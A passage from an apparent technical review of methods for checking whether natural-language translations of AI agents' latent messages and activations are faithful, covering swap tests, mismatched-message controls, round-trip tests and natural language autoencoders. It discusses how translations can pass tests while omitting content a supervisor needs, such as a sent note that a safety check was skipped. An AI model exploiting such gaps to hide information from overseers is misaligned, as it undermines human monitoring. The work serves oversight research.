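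|---|---|---|
| Two agents with a shared code | 1.93 | 0.71 |
| Two people | Not reported | 0.77 |
| Agent and recorded human, belief-based translation | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| Agent and recorded human, direct translation | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Agent and recorded human, random translation | 1.35 | 0.64 |

Belief-based translation earned 0.19 more reward than random translation, which is about a third of the difference between random translation and a shared code. The completion rate hardly differed between the translators, at 0.67 with belief-based translation and 0.64 with vectors chosen at random. If the agent played each of the 100 test games once, that is a difference of three games, and each rate has a standard error of almost 0.05. A shared code gave 0.71, but the fact that belief-based translation came close to this rate is weak evidence that it preserved the messages' meaning, because random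 vectors scored almost as high.

A car can apparently reach its goal in most games without understanding the other driver. The results don't include an agent that received no messages, so it is unclear whether the random vectors confused the agent or just failed to help it. The 1.93 for agents with a shared code isn't a fair upper limit either, because both cars could react to each other in those games, whereas the recorded human could not avoid the agent's car. Some of the shortfall from 1.93 may come from this difference rather than from the translation.

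### Choosing an outcome that depends on the messages

Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, studied translation in Diplomacy, a board game with much more negotiation. Seven European powers compete for territory and send each other private messages before they move. In the variant they used, each player earns points every year for the supply centres it controls and loses points for the military units it keeps, so players do well if they can agree to disarm.

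A language model, Gemma 4, played all seven powers. England, Italy, Russia and Turkey communicated in English, while Germany, France and Austria used German, French or Arabic, depending on the game. A translation system converted every message between the two groups. The researchers tested five systems and ran five games for each system in each language. Since these are human languages, a bilingual person could check any of the translations.

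They first checked that the game depends on communication. In games where everyone used the same language, real messages led to higher welfare than no messages or random ones. A random message was a greeting followed by a number, so it looked like a real message but had no useful content. These baselines help rule out the possibility that players who do well under translation would have done as well without communicating.

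Even so, the average number of points stayed fairly stable across languages and translation systems. Translation had more effect on coordination, which the researchers measured by counting failed or invalid orders and cases where several units tried to occupy the same territory. As in the driving game, the choice of translator affected the broadest measure of success the least.

Translation quality scores correlated only weakly with the players' welfare and coordination across all 75 games, and the systems' ranking by quality did not match their ranking by game results. The researchers scored each translation with COMETQE, a program that estimates quality from the original and the translation, without a human reference translation. In Arabic, for example, the scores ranged from 55.2 for the weakest system to 80.2 for the strongest.

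The reason becomes clearer when the errors are separated by type. Mohammed and colleagues counted several types automatically and calculated how often they occurred together with low quality scores and with failed orders:

| Error | Cases | Correlation with quality score | Correlation with failed orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a preface such as "here is the translation" | 2,142 | −0.93 | 0.03 |
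| Changing or losing a date or other four-digit number | 79 | −0.89 | 0.06 |
| Changing an abbreviation, such as the code for a place on the map | 2,216 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| Translating "disarmament" as "armament" | 46 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

An unnecessary preface greatly lowers a translation's quality score, but players seem to ignore it. Translating "disarmament" as its opposite barely changes the score, even though games with more of these errors had more failed orders. The correlations of 0.32 are modest, and the researchers warn that the figures don't establish what caused the failures. Still, the results suggest that a swap experiment can reveal errors that a general judgement of quality misses.

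Translation made coordination worse in French and Arabic games but, oddly, better in German ones. The researchers suspect that the systems made the messages more formal when translating from German into English. One system produced "I welcome your decision very much." Games with more such changes tended to have fewer failed orders, but the correlation, −0.27, was not statistically significant. Whatever the explanation, a swap test for faithfulness should count an improvement as a difference, because it is also a sign that translation changed something.

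This experiment cannot show whether a particular translation caused a particular order to fail, because the players chose their words and moves partly at random and each game went differently.

### Comparing the same question with and without translation

Agrawal, Feng and Leung (2026), in *Translating the Translator*, used a design that allows paired comparisons. They also studied human languages, to learn what happens when agents serving speakers of other languages must communicate with each other in English. One agent read a passage in Spanish, Arabic, Chinese or Hindi and extracted the facts needed to answer a question. A second agent, which could not see the passage, answered from those facts. It received the same facts in their original language in one condition and in English translation in the other.

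Each language had 300 questions, and the model always chose the most likely next token, so random variation could not explain the differences. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

| Language | Correct with original facts | Correct through English | Correct only with original facts | Correct only through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 55.3% | 42.3% | 66 questions | 27 questions |
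| Arabic | 43.0% | 26.3% | 67 questions | 17 questions |
| Chinese | 51.0% | 23.3% | 102 questions | 19 questions |
| Hindi | 44.3% | 13.7% | 106 questions | 14 questions |

In Spanish, accuracy fell by 13 points, but the switch to English changed whether the answer was correct for 93 of the 300 questions, or 31%. The 27 gains cancel out 27 of the 66 losses, so more than half of these changes don't show up in the average. Checking only whether each answer is correct could still miss cases where the agent gave two different wrong answers.

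Agrawal and colleagues tested the differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where exactly one condition was correct. If translation made no difference to accuracy, these questions should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 106 to 14 would almost never occur by chance. The test suits their question of whether using English lowers accuracy, but it is less suitable for judging faithfulness. If a translation made 50 wrong answers right and 50 right answers wrong, the test would show no significant difference, even though the results of 100 questions had changed. An experimenter interested in faithfulness should compare the total number of changed answers with the number that change when the receiver gets the original message twice.

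The drop in accuracy also measures more than the translation of the facts. The second agent received the question in English and answered in English, and a third agent translated the answer back into the original language. Agrawal and colleagues included this last step because a real user would need an answer in their own language. An error could therefore come from the translation of the facts, the second agent's work in English, or the translation of the answer.

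They examined 20 of the failures. In one, the first translation clearly mistranslated the name of the American football player Kony Ealy as "Be Like Eli", which led the second agent to answer "Eli Manning", a different player. In another, "Sierra Freeway" became "Sierra Highway", which failed the exact match although it means nearly the same thing. Near-matches like this may be particularly common in Chinese, where accuracy fell by 27.7 points but a score that gives partial credit for shared words fell by only 18.1.

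To find the source of the errors, the researchers compared the translated facts with the correct English answer. The overlap averaged 84 out of 100 when the final answer was right and 57 when it was wrong. This fits with the first translation often losing the answer, but the first agent may also have failed to extract it in the original language. A better check would use the English versions of the passages, which exist because the dataset was professionally translated from English. If the second agent also did badly with facts extracted from the English passage, its errors on the translated facts would not show that the translation was unfaithful.

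### When an unfamiliar format causes the failure

A receiver can fail on an accurate translation because it has not learned to use messages in that form. Interlat, the system presented in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, is a useful comparison because each latent message has an English counterpart. The sender writes a plan, and the latent message consists of the hidden states the model computed while writing it. The researchers trained a receiver to act on the hidden states and then replaced them with the written plan. Because the sender wrote the plan itself, there is less reason to suspect errors in its content than in a translator's output.

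They tested the agents on mathematics problems and on household tasks in a simulated home. Some of the household tasks were similar to the training tasks ("seen") and some were new. The receiver for the household tasks was a Qwen model with seven billion parameters.

| Setup | Seen household tasks | New household tasks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlat receiver with hidden states | 70.48% | 65.42% | 36.88% |
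| Interlat receiver with the written plan instead | 64.29% | 62.44% | 34.35% |
| Interlat receiver with no message | 62.14% | 62.19% | 33.27% |
| Separate agent trained on written plans | 67.14% | 64.93% | 38.35% |
| Separate agent trained without plans | 65.71% | 62.69% | 36.25% |

Replacing the hidden states with the English plan removed most of the benefit of communication. On seen household tasks, the receiver did only about two points better with the plan than with no message. Judged by the swap alone, the plan seems to lack most of what the hidden states convey.

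But the agent trained on written plans did much better with them, and on the mathematics problems it even outperformed the receiver given hidden states. Written plans are evidently useful to an agent trained to use them. With no message, the Interlat receiver scored 62.14% on seen household tasks, compared with 65.71% for an agent trained without plans, which suggests that removing the kind of message it was trained to receive was itself harmful. On the same tasks, a Llama receiver scored slightly lower with the written plan (62.86%) than with no message (63.57%), while a Llama agent trained on plans reached 69.35%.

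An unfamiliar format is probably not the whole explanation. During training, the researchers replaced part or sometimes all of the latent message with the embeddings of the words in the plan, so the receiver had some practice with text. They argue that hidden states preserve several possible lines of reasoning, whereas a written plan records only one. If so, the plan leaves something out. Their experiment can't separate this loss of content from the effect of the format. An experimenter could try to separate them by training a receiver on both formats until it does equally well on messages known to have the same content, and then running the swap.

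Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a similar difficulty with activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of the couplet about the carrot, the English description of one of its activations suggested that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then used the reconstructor to turn the edited text into an activation. Replacing the original activation with this one did not change the model's behavior.

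The description may have been wrong about the plan, but the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the model's planning of rhymes. The researchers suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at a different layer, may be spread over several positions in the text, or may not survive reconstruction well enough. A swap can therefore fail even when the description is correct, because the replacement was made in the wrong place.

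A gentler intervention did work on Opus 4.6. The researchers reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, subtracted the first from the second, and added the difference to the model's real activation. This preserves information in the activation that is missing from the description. When the added difference was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model most often rhymed with "mouse" or "house". However, this succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

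Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the added vector might just have made the model more likely to write that word. In another experiment, the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed the description to mention a penalty instead of a reward, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. They concluded that the description had captured a belief that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation: the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a new instruction saying that even numbers are penalised. The result shows that the edited words have the expected effect, but the original activation might represent an instruction or a tendency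 to give a certain answer rather than a belief.

Edits of this kind could also make swap tests of messages more precise. An experimenter could change one claim in the translation of a latent message, convert the edited text back into a latent message, and see whether the receiver's action changes as the new claim implies. Replacing a message with its whole translation can only show that something in the translation was good enough for the task.

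### What a passing translation can still get wrong

A receiver may not use everything in a message. Suppose a sender reports where a package is and adds that it skipped a safety check. If the receiver's only job is to collect the package, it will act the same on a translation that omits the skipped check. But a supervisor reading that translation would miss the information that mattered most to them.

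In some tasks, the receiver may not need the message at all, so almost any translation would pass a swap test. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) tested five models from three families on mathematics problems, multiple-choice science questions and questions about passages containing altered facts. Giving the receiver a message from another example had a large effect when the receiver needed information that only the sender had, and a small or undetectable effect when it could manage without that information. Training can also produce a receiver that ignores its messages. Interlat's receiver learned to rely on the task description alone when the researchers removed the part of its training that rewarded it for responding differently to the right message and a message from another task.

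A translation may also fail only in situations the experimenter did not try. If an error changes the receiver's action in one of every 500 episodes, a test with 100 episodes has an 82% chance of missing it. Even after 300 episodes without a change, the translation could still change the action about 1% of the time. This matters most for rare messages, such as warnings, which may not appear in a random sample.

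A mistranslation may not affect the receiver's actions until later. In the Diplomacy experiment, the language model summarised each phase's messages and used the summary as the player's memory in later phases. A player could make the same move after a mistranslated promise as after the original, but remember the false version and act on it the following year. Comparing only the next move would miss this. Experimenters could learn more by letting the game continue, but they would then have to run many games to distinguish the effect of the translation from ordinary variation.

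A capable receiver can also repair a bad translation. One of the English messages in the Diplomacy experiment expressed hope for "welfare and disarmament", but the Arabic translation turned the second word into "armament". A player who knew that the game rewards small armies might guess the intended meaning and act as though the translation had been correct. The translation would then seem faithful only because the receiver knew the game. Experimenters can reduce this problem by choosing episodes in which the receiver can't infer the answer from context. For example, the sender could choose between two equally sensible meeting places, so that the receiver needs the translation to know where to go.

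## Control messages: does the receiver use the content at all?

A receiver that ignores its messages will act the same on any translation, so it would pass a swap test even if the translator turned every message into the same sentence. To detect this, experimenters also give the receiver control messages, which lack the right content. A control message can be empty, random, or mismatched (produced by the sender for a different episode). If the receiver acts the same on a mismatched message as on the right one, a successful swap is no evidence that the translation is faithful.

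### Informative messages that nobody uses

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn to signal even when no agent is listening.

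Pairs of neural-network agents were trained on a simple game. In each round, both agents saw a table of the payoffs for every combination of actions, sent each other a symbol, and then acted at the same time. The payoffs changed at random between rounds. After training, an agent's symbol carried some information about the action it was about to take. In games with two actions per agent, the mutual information between symbol and action was 0.202.

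The researchers then trained new agents in the same way, but replaced each symbol with a random one before the other agent received it. The mutual information between the symbol an agent sent and its own action was 0.198, almost the same as before, even though the sent symbol could not have influenced the other agent. Changing the symbol also had little effect on the receiver in the normal game. In 89% of two-action games, the symbol's measured influence was within 2% of the value for no influence.

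The symbols were informative because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its symbol. When the researchers gave the two choices separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.028. The receivers had little use for the symbols because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoff table.

Suppose a translator rendered one of these symbols as "I will choose the first action." A reader could use this to predict the sender's move, so the translation would do well on a reader test. It would also pass a swap test, but so would "I will choose the second action." Someone reading the log would probably conclude, wrongly, that the agents used their messages to coordinate.

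This problem arises only in some tasks. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, points out that agents can't succeed in simple reference games, such as picking the right photograph, without a working communication code. In more complex environments, communication may play only a supporting role, so researchers first have to establish whether the agents use it.

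Records of past games may not show whether the receiver uses a message's content. Lowe and colleagues describe a sender that always announces its action truthfully and a receiver that always chooses the best reply. Since the payoffs are random, each announcement leads to each reply equally often over many games. The records would therefore show no overall relationship between messages and replies, even though the receiver relies on every message. An experimenter can detect that reliance by changing the message while keeping the payoffs the same.

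### Separating the content of a message from its presence

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu applied this kind of test to LatentMAS, a system in which language-model agents pass on their key-value caches. They kept the receiver's prompt, weights and text-generation settings the same and gave it one of four inputs:

- the current message, which the sender produced for the problem at hand
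- no message
- a mismatched message of similar length, which the sender produced for another problem in the same test set
- a message that the receiver produced for itself, using about as much computation as the sender

| Comparison | What the difference in accuracy measures |
|---|---|
| Current message minus no message | The overall effect of communication |
| Mismatched message minus no message | The presence effect: how a message without this problem's content changes accuracy |
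| Current message minus mismatched message | The content effect: what the content for this problem adds |
| Current message minus self-generated message | What a separate sender adds |

The overall effect is always the sum of the presence effect and the content effect. Zhang and Emu measured them for two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters (4B and 8B). The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science). The effects are in percentage points:

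| Model and test | Problems | Overall effect | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| 8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, a mismatched message lowered the 4B model's accuracy by about six points, and the right content recovered most of that loss, which is why communication appears to make almost no difference overall. On MATH-500, communication raised the same model's accuracy by 15 points, but more than half of that gain also appeared when the message was about a different problem. A translation could preserve that part of the gain without conveying anything about the actual problem.

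The estimates are imprecise because the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the 4B model's content effect on MATH-500 runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, and the researchers ran each MATH-500 problem with only one random seed. On the 60 GSM8K problems, the presence and content effects both changed sign between the 4B and 8B models, which could easily be chance with so few problems.

A larger audit of the same system, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by Cheng, Das and Ramnath, supports this explanation. It used 500 problems and five random seeds per condition. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver scored 92.36% alone, 90.76% with the right message and 89.24% with a mismatched one. The overall effect of −1.60 points is the sum of a presence effect of −3.12 and a content effect of +1.52. The signs match those in Zhang and Emu's results, but the presence and content effects are smaller. The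 8B receiver scored 93.68% with either message, so the negative content effect did not reappear.

Giving the receiver a message it generated itself tests whether it needs another agent to provide the content. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver did about two points better with its own message than with the sender's, although this difference could be due to chance. The right content was useful, but there is no sign that it had to come from another agent. In such a task, a translator that could see the problem might write an equally useful message without reading the sender's.

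### Changing one fact

The effect of content is much clearer when only the sender has the information the receiver needs. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* reports three such experiments. In one, the receiver had to follow a chain of two to four facts, some of which only the sender could see. It answered 8.6% of questions correctly without a message, 72.9% with the right message and 9.3% with a mismatched one. The content effect, which is the difference between the right and mismatched messages, was 63.6 points (95% confidence interval 61.5 to 65.8).

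The researchers also changed a fact in the sender's context and left the receiver's context unchanged. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and chose the answer implied by the new fact in 72.9%. So in at least 16.5% of cases, it changed to an answer that the new fact did not imply. Counting only how often the answer changed would have overestimated how reliably the receiver picked up the fact.

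### How the choice of control changes the verdict

A mismatched message can mislead the receiver, so it isn't necessarily neutral. The other two experiments with the diffusion agents show how large this effect can be. In the code task, one agent knows which of ten slots it needs a code for, and the other has the table of codes. In the science task, which uses questions from the QASC dataset, each agent has one of the two facts needed to choose among eight answers.

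| Task | No message | Right message | Mismatched message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Finding a code | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

Without a message, the receiver in the code task is right about one time in ten, no better than guessing. With a mismatched message, it is wrong every time. In the science task, the receiver scores 8.2 points higher with the right message than with no message, and 34.0 points higher than with a mismatched one. The researchers took each mismatched message from a question whose correct answer had a different label, and they had trained the messages to preserve the correct answer's label. A mismatched message therefore probably directed the receiver to a particular wrong answer.

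Suppose a translation of the science messages loses all their content, and the receiver scores 72.6%, the same as with no message. The translation preserves none of the 8.2-point gain over the no-message condition, but it preserves 25.8 points, or 76%, of the 34.0-point gain over the mismatched condition.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath included a more neutral control. Their sender saw a list that paired four invented names with four invented words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a particular word. With the right message, an 8B receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a mismatched message, it was right 11% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, because about 64% of its answers followed the list in the mismatched message. With the neutral control, a message based on a similar list that could not answer the question, it got between 23%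 and 25% right, about the same as guessing.

It may seem simpler to replace the message with zeros, but this can damage the receiver. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail on input unlike anything it had in training, even if the messages never contained useful information. On a set of medical exam questions, Cheng, Das and Ramnath's 8B receiver scored as follows:

| Message | Accuracy |
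|---|---|
| Right message | 75.20% |
| Mismatched message | 74.80% |
| No message | 64.20% |
| Zeros in place of the message | 60.52% |

The right message raised accuracy by 14.68 points compared with zeros, and nearly all of that gain remained when the message concerned a different patient. Some of the gain came from the format of the answers. The scoring program could not find a valid answer in 554 of 2,500 responses without a message, compared with 34 with the right message. If an English translation raised accuracy to 74.80%, an experimenter using only zeros as a control would conclude that it preserved 97% of the message's effect. The mismatched control shows that no medical content was needed to reach that score.

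Random vectors can be even more disruptive. On GSM8K, they reduced the accuracy of Cheng, Das and Ramnath's 8B receiver from about 93% to almost zero. In the household tasks from *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, random vectors with a mean of zero reduced a small receiver's success rate from 50.48% with no message to 13.81%. But a larger receiver succeeded 65.71% of the time with random vectors that had the same mean and spread as real messages, compared with 64.29% with the sender's written plan and 61.43% with messages from a different task. The written plan therefore looks slightly harmful when compared with these random vectors and slightly useful when compared with messages from a different task.

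For most swap tests, the best main control is probably a mismatched message with the same format and length as the original, alongside a condition with no message. Where possible, a neutral message like the one based on an unhelpful list can show how much of the gap comes from misleading content.

### Replacing more and more of a message

*LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how a receiver responds when only part of its message is wrong. LatBridge lets agents built on different language models exchange latent messages through a third model, the bridge. In these experiments, the receiver got a fixed instruction and the message but never saw the problem, so it depended heavily on the message's content.

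The researchers replaced between 10% and 100% of the vectors in the bridge's output with vectors from another problem. They chose one of similar length, from the same area of mathematics or the same type of household task, and rescaled its vectors to match the originals. Accuracy fell as they replaced more of the message:

| Receiver and task | Original message | Fully replaced message |
|---|---|---|
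| Qwen, mathematics | 22.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama, mathematics | 10.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, next household action | 30.4% | 7.5% |
| Llama, next household action | 21.8% | 6.5% |

The replacement came from a similar problem, so the loss of accuracy reflects details of the problem and not just its general subject. The remaining 7.5% and 6.5% on household tasks may reflect actions common to many tasks of the same type. The results for partial replacement are harder to interpret, since a mixture of two messages might disrupt the receiver in ways that missing content would not. These tests also used only one random choice of which vectors to replace.

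LatBridge has a faster mode that illustrates why accuracy alone is weak evidence of what the sender contributed. This mode builds the receiver's input from the task prompt, without the sender's vectors. With the larger models, it averaged 50.5% on mathematics, compared with 28.7% in the normal mode. Changing the sender model left every score unchanged. Because the input contained nothing from the sender, a translation of it could not reveal anything the sender had contributed.

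### Adding a translation to the comparison

These audits tested original messages, not English translations of them. To test a translation with the same design, the experimenter would add it as another condition, giving it to the receiver in the same saved situations as the original message and the controls.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the receiver succeeds in 90% of episodes with the original message, 48% with a mismatched one and 84% with the translation. The original content is worth 42 points (90 − 48), and the translation keeps 36 of them (84 − 48):

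share of the content effect kept = (84 − 48) / (90 − 48) = 36/42 ≈ 86%

The 86% figure is more informative than the raw scores of 84% for the translation and 90% for the original, because a receiver with the wrong message already succeeds almost half the time. However, it doesn't mean that 86% of the translation's claims are true, because the translation could omit or misstate anything that doesn't affect success in this task.

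The share is also uncertain. With a separate set of 200 episodes for each condition, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 101%. Using the same episodes in every condition would usually narrow the interval. The share is too unstable to be useful if the content effect is only a few points, as in most of Zhang and Emu's tests, and it is undefined if the effect is zero. In either case, the experimenter should choose a task that depends more on the message.

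Another control is to give the receiver an English translation of a message from a different episode. The original and the translation differ in format as well as content, and a receiver may handle irrelevant English better than irrelevant vectors. Suppose the receiver in the invented example succeeds in 72% of episodes with these mismatched translations, perhaps because it recognises that the text is irrelevant and solves the task alone. The right English content then adds only 12 points (84 − 72), and much of the apparent 86% comes from the change of format.

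A translation can also be more useful to the receiver than the original message. Cheng, Das and Ramnath gave their word-list task to agents connected by C2C, a system that converts one model's cache into a form another model can use. The receiver answered correctly 23% of the time whether it got the matching message or a mismatched one, so they detected no transfer of the facts. When they put the facts in the receiver's prompt in English, it answered correctly 99.8% of the time. A translation that stated those facts might accurately describe the information the sender had, but not anything the receiver had been able to use.

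### Equal success, different actions

Even a translation that keeps the whole content effect may change what the receiver does in individual episodes. If the invented example has 100 episodes, the drop from 90 successes to 84 could come from six new failures, or from 16 new failures and ten new successes.

Changes like this are common when developers compress language models to make them cheaper to run. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and the originals. In 145 of them, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those, they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, compression changed about a third of the results on a 198-question test without changing the accuracy, because 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became right.

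Two successful episodes can also involve different actions. If a message means "take the north road" but is translated as "take the south road", the receiver may reach its destination with either version. The two would look equivalent in a test that records only arrivals, even though an observer who read the translation would look for the receiver on the wrong road.

Experimenters can detect this by comparing the receiver's actions. Suppose, in the invented example, that the receiver repeats its original action in 95% of episodes when it gets the original message again, 40% when it gets a mismatched message and 70% when it gets the translation. The translation then keeps 30 of the 55 percentage points that separate the original message from a mismatched one, or about 55%, compared with 86% when measured by success.

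If the receiver is a language model, an experimenter can also compare the probabilities it assigns to its next word, as Zhang and Emu did. This detects small changes without the noise of random word choice. But they found that a message could greatly change the first word's probabilities without improving the final answer, or improve the answer while barely changing those probabilities. When the receiver writes a long solution before acting, its final action is a better guide to whether the translation changed its decision.

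## Round-trip tests: rebuilding the original from the translation

A round-trip test compares the original message only with a version rebuilt from the translation, so it doesn't need a receiver or a task that depends on the message. Nobody has to write a reference translation or label examples by hand. A computer can calculate the score for millions of examples, so researchers can use it to train a translator as well as test one.

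### Round-trip checks in machine translation

People who cannot read a language have long checked translations into it by translating them back. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) credits a 1970 paper by Brislin with establishing the method. Users of free online translation systems later adopted it, and *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) explained why it could mislead them.

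The main objection to round-trip tests is that errors in the two directions can cancel out. One system translated "tit for tat" literally into meaningless Portuguese, then turned the Portuguese back into "tit for tat". In another case, an acceptable Italian translation came back as garbled English, so the bad result didn't show which direction had gone wrong.

Somers tested whether such cases average out over longer texts. Five online systems each translated four texts of about 100 sentences and then translated them back. Somers scored both steps with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference text. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.04. With a second measure it was 0.61, which Somers still considered too weak to be useful. When these systems could not analyse a sentence, they translated it word by word, and translating the resulting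 nonsense back recovered many of the original words. Both measures reward matching words even when the sentence makes no sense, so Somers accepted that human judges might have given different results.

Round-trip tests work better with newer systems. *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023) attributes the earlier failures to older systems that copied words across, and found that round trips through neural systems do predict the quality of the forward translation. Skorobogat and colleagues compared the round-trip scores of six models with ratings from users of LMArena, a website where people judge chatbots' answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, although the six were three models, each tested with and without extended reasoning. The researchers also tried 480 translations designed to cause the classic problems, using features such as idioms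 and words with several meanings, and the models ranked in much the same order as on the main test.

A round-trip test can rank systems reliably and still be unreliable for a single translation. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) cites earlier work in which round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. Someone supervising agents will often need to know whether a particular message was translated faithfully.

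Oksanen also provides recent evidence that errors can cancel. The study planted single errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, for example by weakening "must" to "should", and had a language model translate the text back into English so that an expert who reads only English could compare it with the original. After training on the same manufacturer's manuals, the model concealed many errors that it had left visible before this training, especially weakened obligations. It had apparently learned the usual wording of such manuals and restored it. Its translation-quality scores rose with the same training. A separately trained model that compared the original manual with the translation caught most of the errors, but that approach needs examples of correct translations, which nobody has for latent messages.

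Using one model for both directions is also a problem because the scores combine the quality of the forward and return translations. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests language models in 30 languages this way, acknowledges this. It uses round trips anyway because automatic judges can compare two English sentences more reliably than they can assess a sentence in Fijian or Dzongkha.

A round-trip test translates an agent's unreadable message into natural language and back, then compares the result with the original, which means comparing two unreadable messages. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested a similar round trip with Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist scripture. It translated English versions of 3,000 passages back into Pali and compared their wording with that of the originals. Reviewing the worst-scoring fifth of the passages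 would have caught 67.1% of the major errors, although only 23.2% of the reviewed passages would have contained one. The round trip therefore detected real errors, but a simpler score, based mainly on how unusual the original passage was, would have caught 71.0% with the same amount of review.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, are the main example of a round-trip test for vectors. They translate a model's activations rather than messages between agents, but the agents in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* exchange hidden states, which are also activations. Since nobody knows what an activation encodes, Anthropic judges a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

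The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, which stays unchanged. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector in four or five short pieces of text. The researchers insert the activation at one place in the prompt, where a word's embedding would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.

The reconstructor contains only the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. In the main experiments, that layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The reconstructor reads the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned affine map then multiplies the reconstructor's own activation at the end of that prompt by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is necessary because the output would otherwise be the model's state after reading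 a prompt about the activation, which differs from the activation itself.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has not been trained on activations in place of words, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They cut off a large number of texts at random points and record the activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each shortened text and writes a summary of the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. For a text about Korean history that stops partway through the phrase "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude notes that the dynasty's name needs completing and that the story has reached a cabinet meeting on the following day. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

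Claude receives the text but not the activation, so its summaries are informed guesses about what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries are also written in short paragraphs with bold headings, and this style persists through the rest of training.

The two models then train together to reduce the reconstruction loss:

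L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from the description. The double bars with the square mean that the two vectors are subtracted, number by number, and the squares of the differences added up. Each training step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
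2. The reconstructor builds an activation from each description, and a program calculates the squared error.
3. The reconstructor's weights change slightly to reduce the error, as in ordinary supervised training.
4. The verbalizer's weights change to make descriptions with smaller errors more likely.

The fourth step uses reinforcement learning to train the verbalizer, with a reward for each complete description. In the versions trained on open models, the reward is relative to other descriptions of the same activation. For example, if three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the first two become more likely and the third less likely.

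With this reward alone, the verbalizer could drift towards any text that the reconstructor could decode. The researchers therefore add a penalty based on the KL divergence between the verbalizer's next-word probabilities and those of an earlier reference version. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the same method with the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Their reference was the verbalizer from the end of the warm start, and they gave the penalty a weight of 0.01. They trained for 500 steps, with 256 activations per step and eight descriptions per activation, or about a million descriptions in total. The penalty keeps the wording close to readable English, but it doesn't favour true sentences over false ones that sound just as natural.

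### What the reconstruction score means

The fraction of variance explained compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary in the first place:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the average activation)

A small example uses four activations of two numbers each. Their average is (0, 0).

| Activation | Squared distance from the average | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
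|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.8, 0) | 0.04 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−0.8, 0) | 0.04 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0.8) | 0.04 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Average | 1 | | 0.28 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.28/1 = 0.72. Three of the reconstructions are close, but the fourth is the average activation, so the reconstructor recovered nothing specific from that description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the score by about the same amount. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

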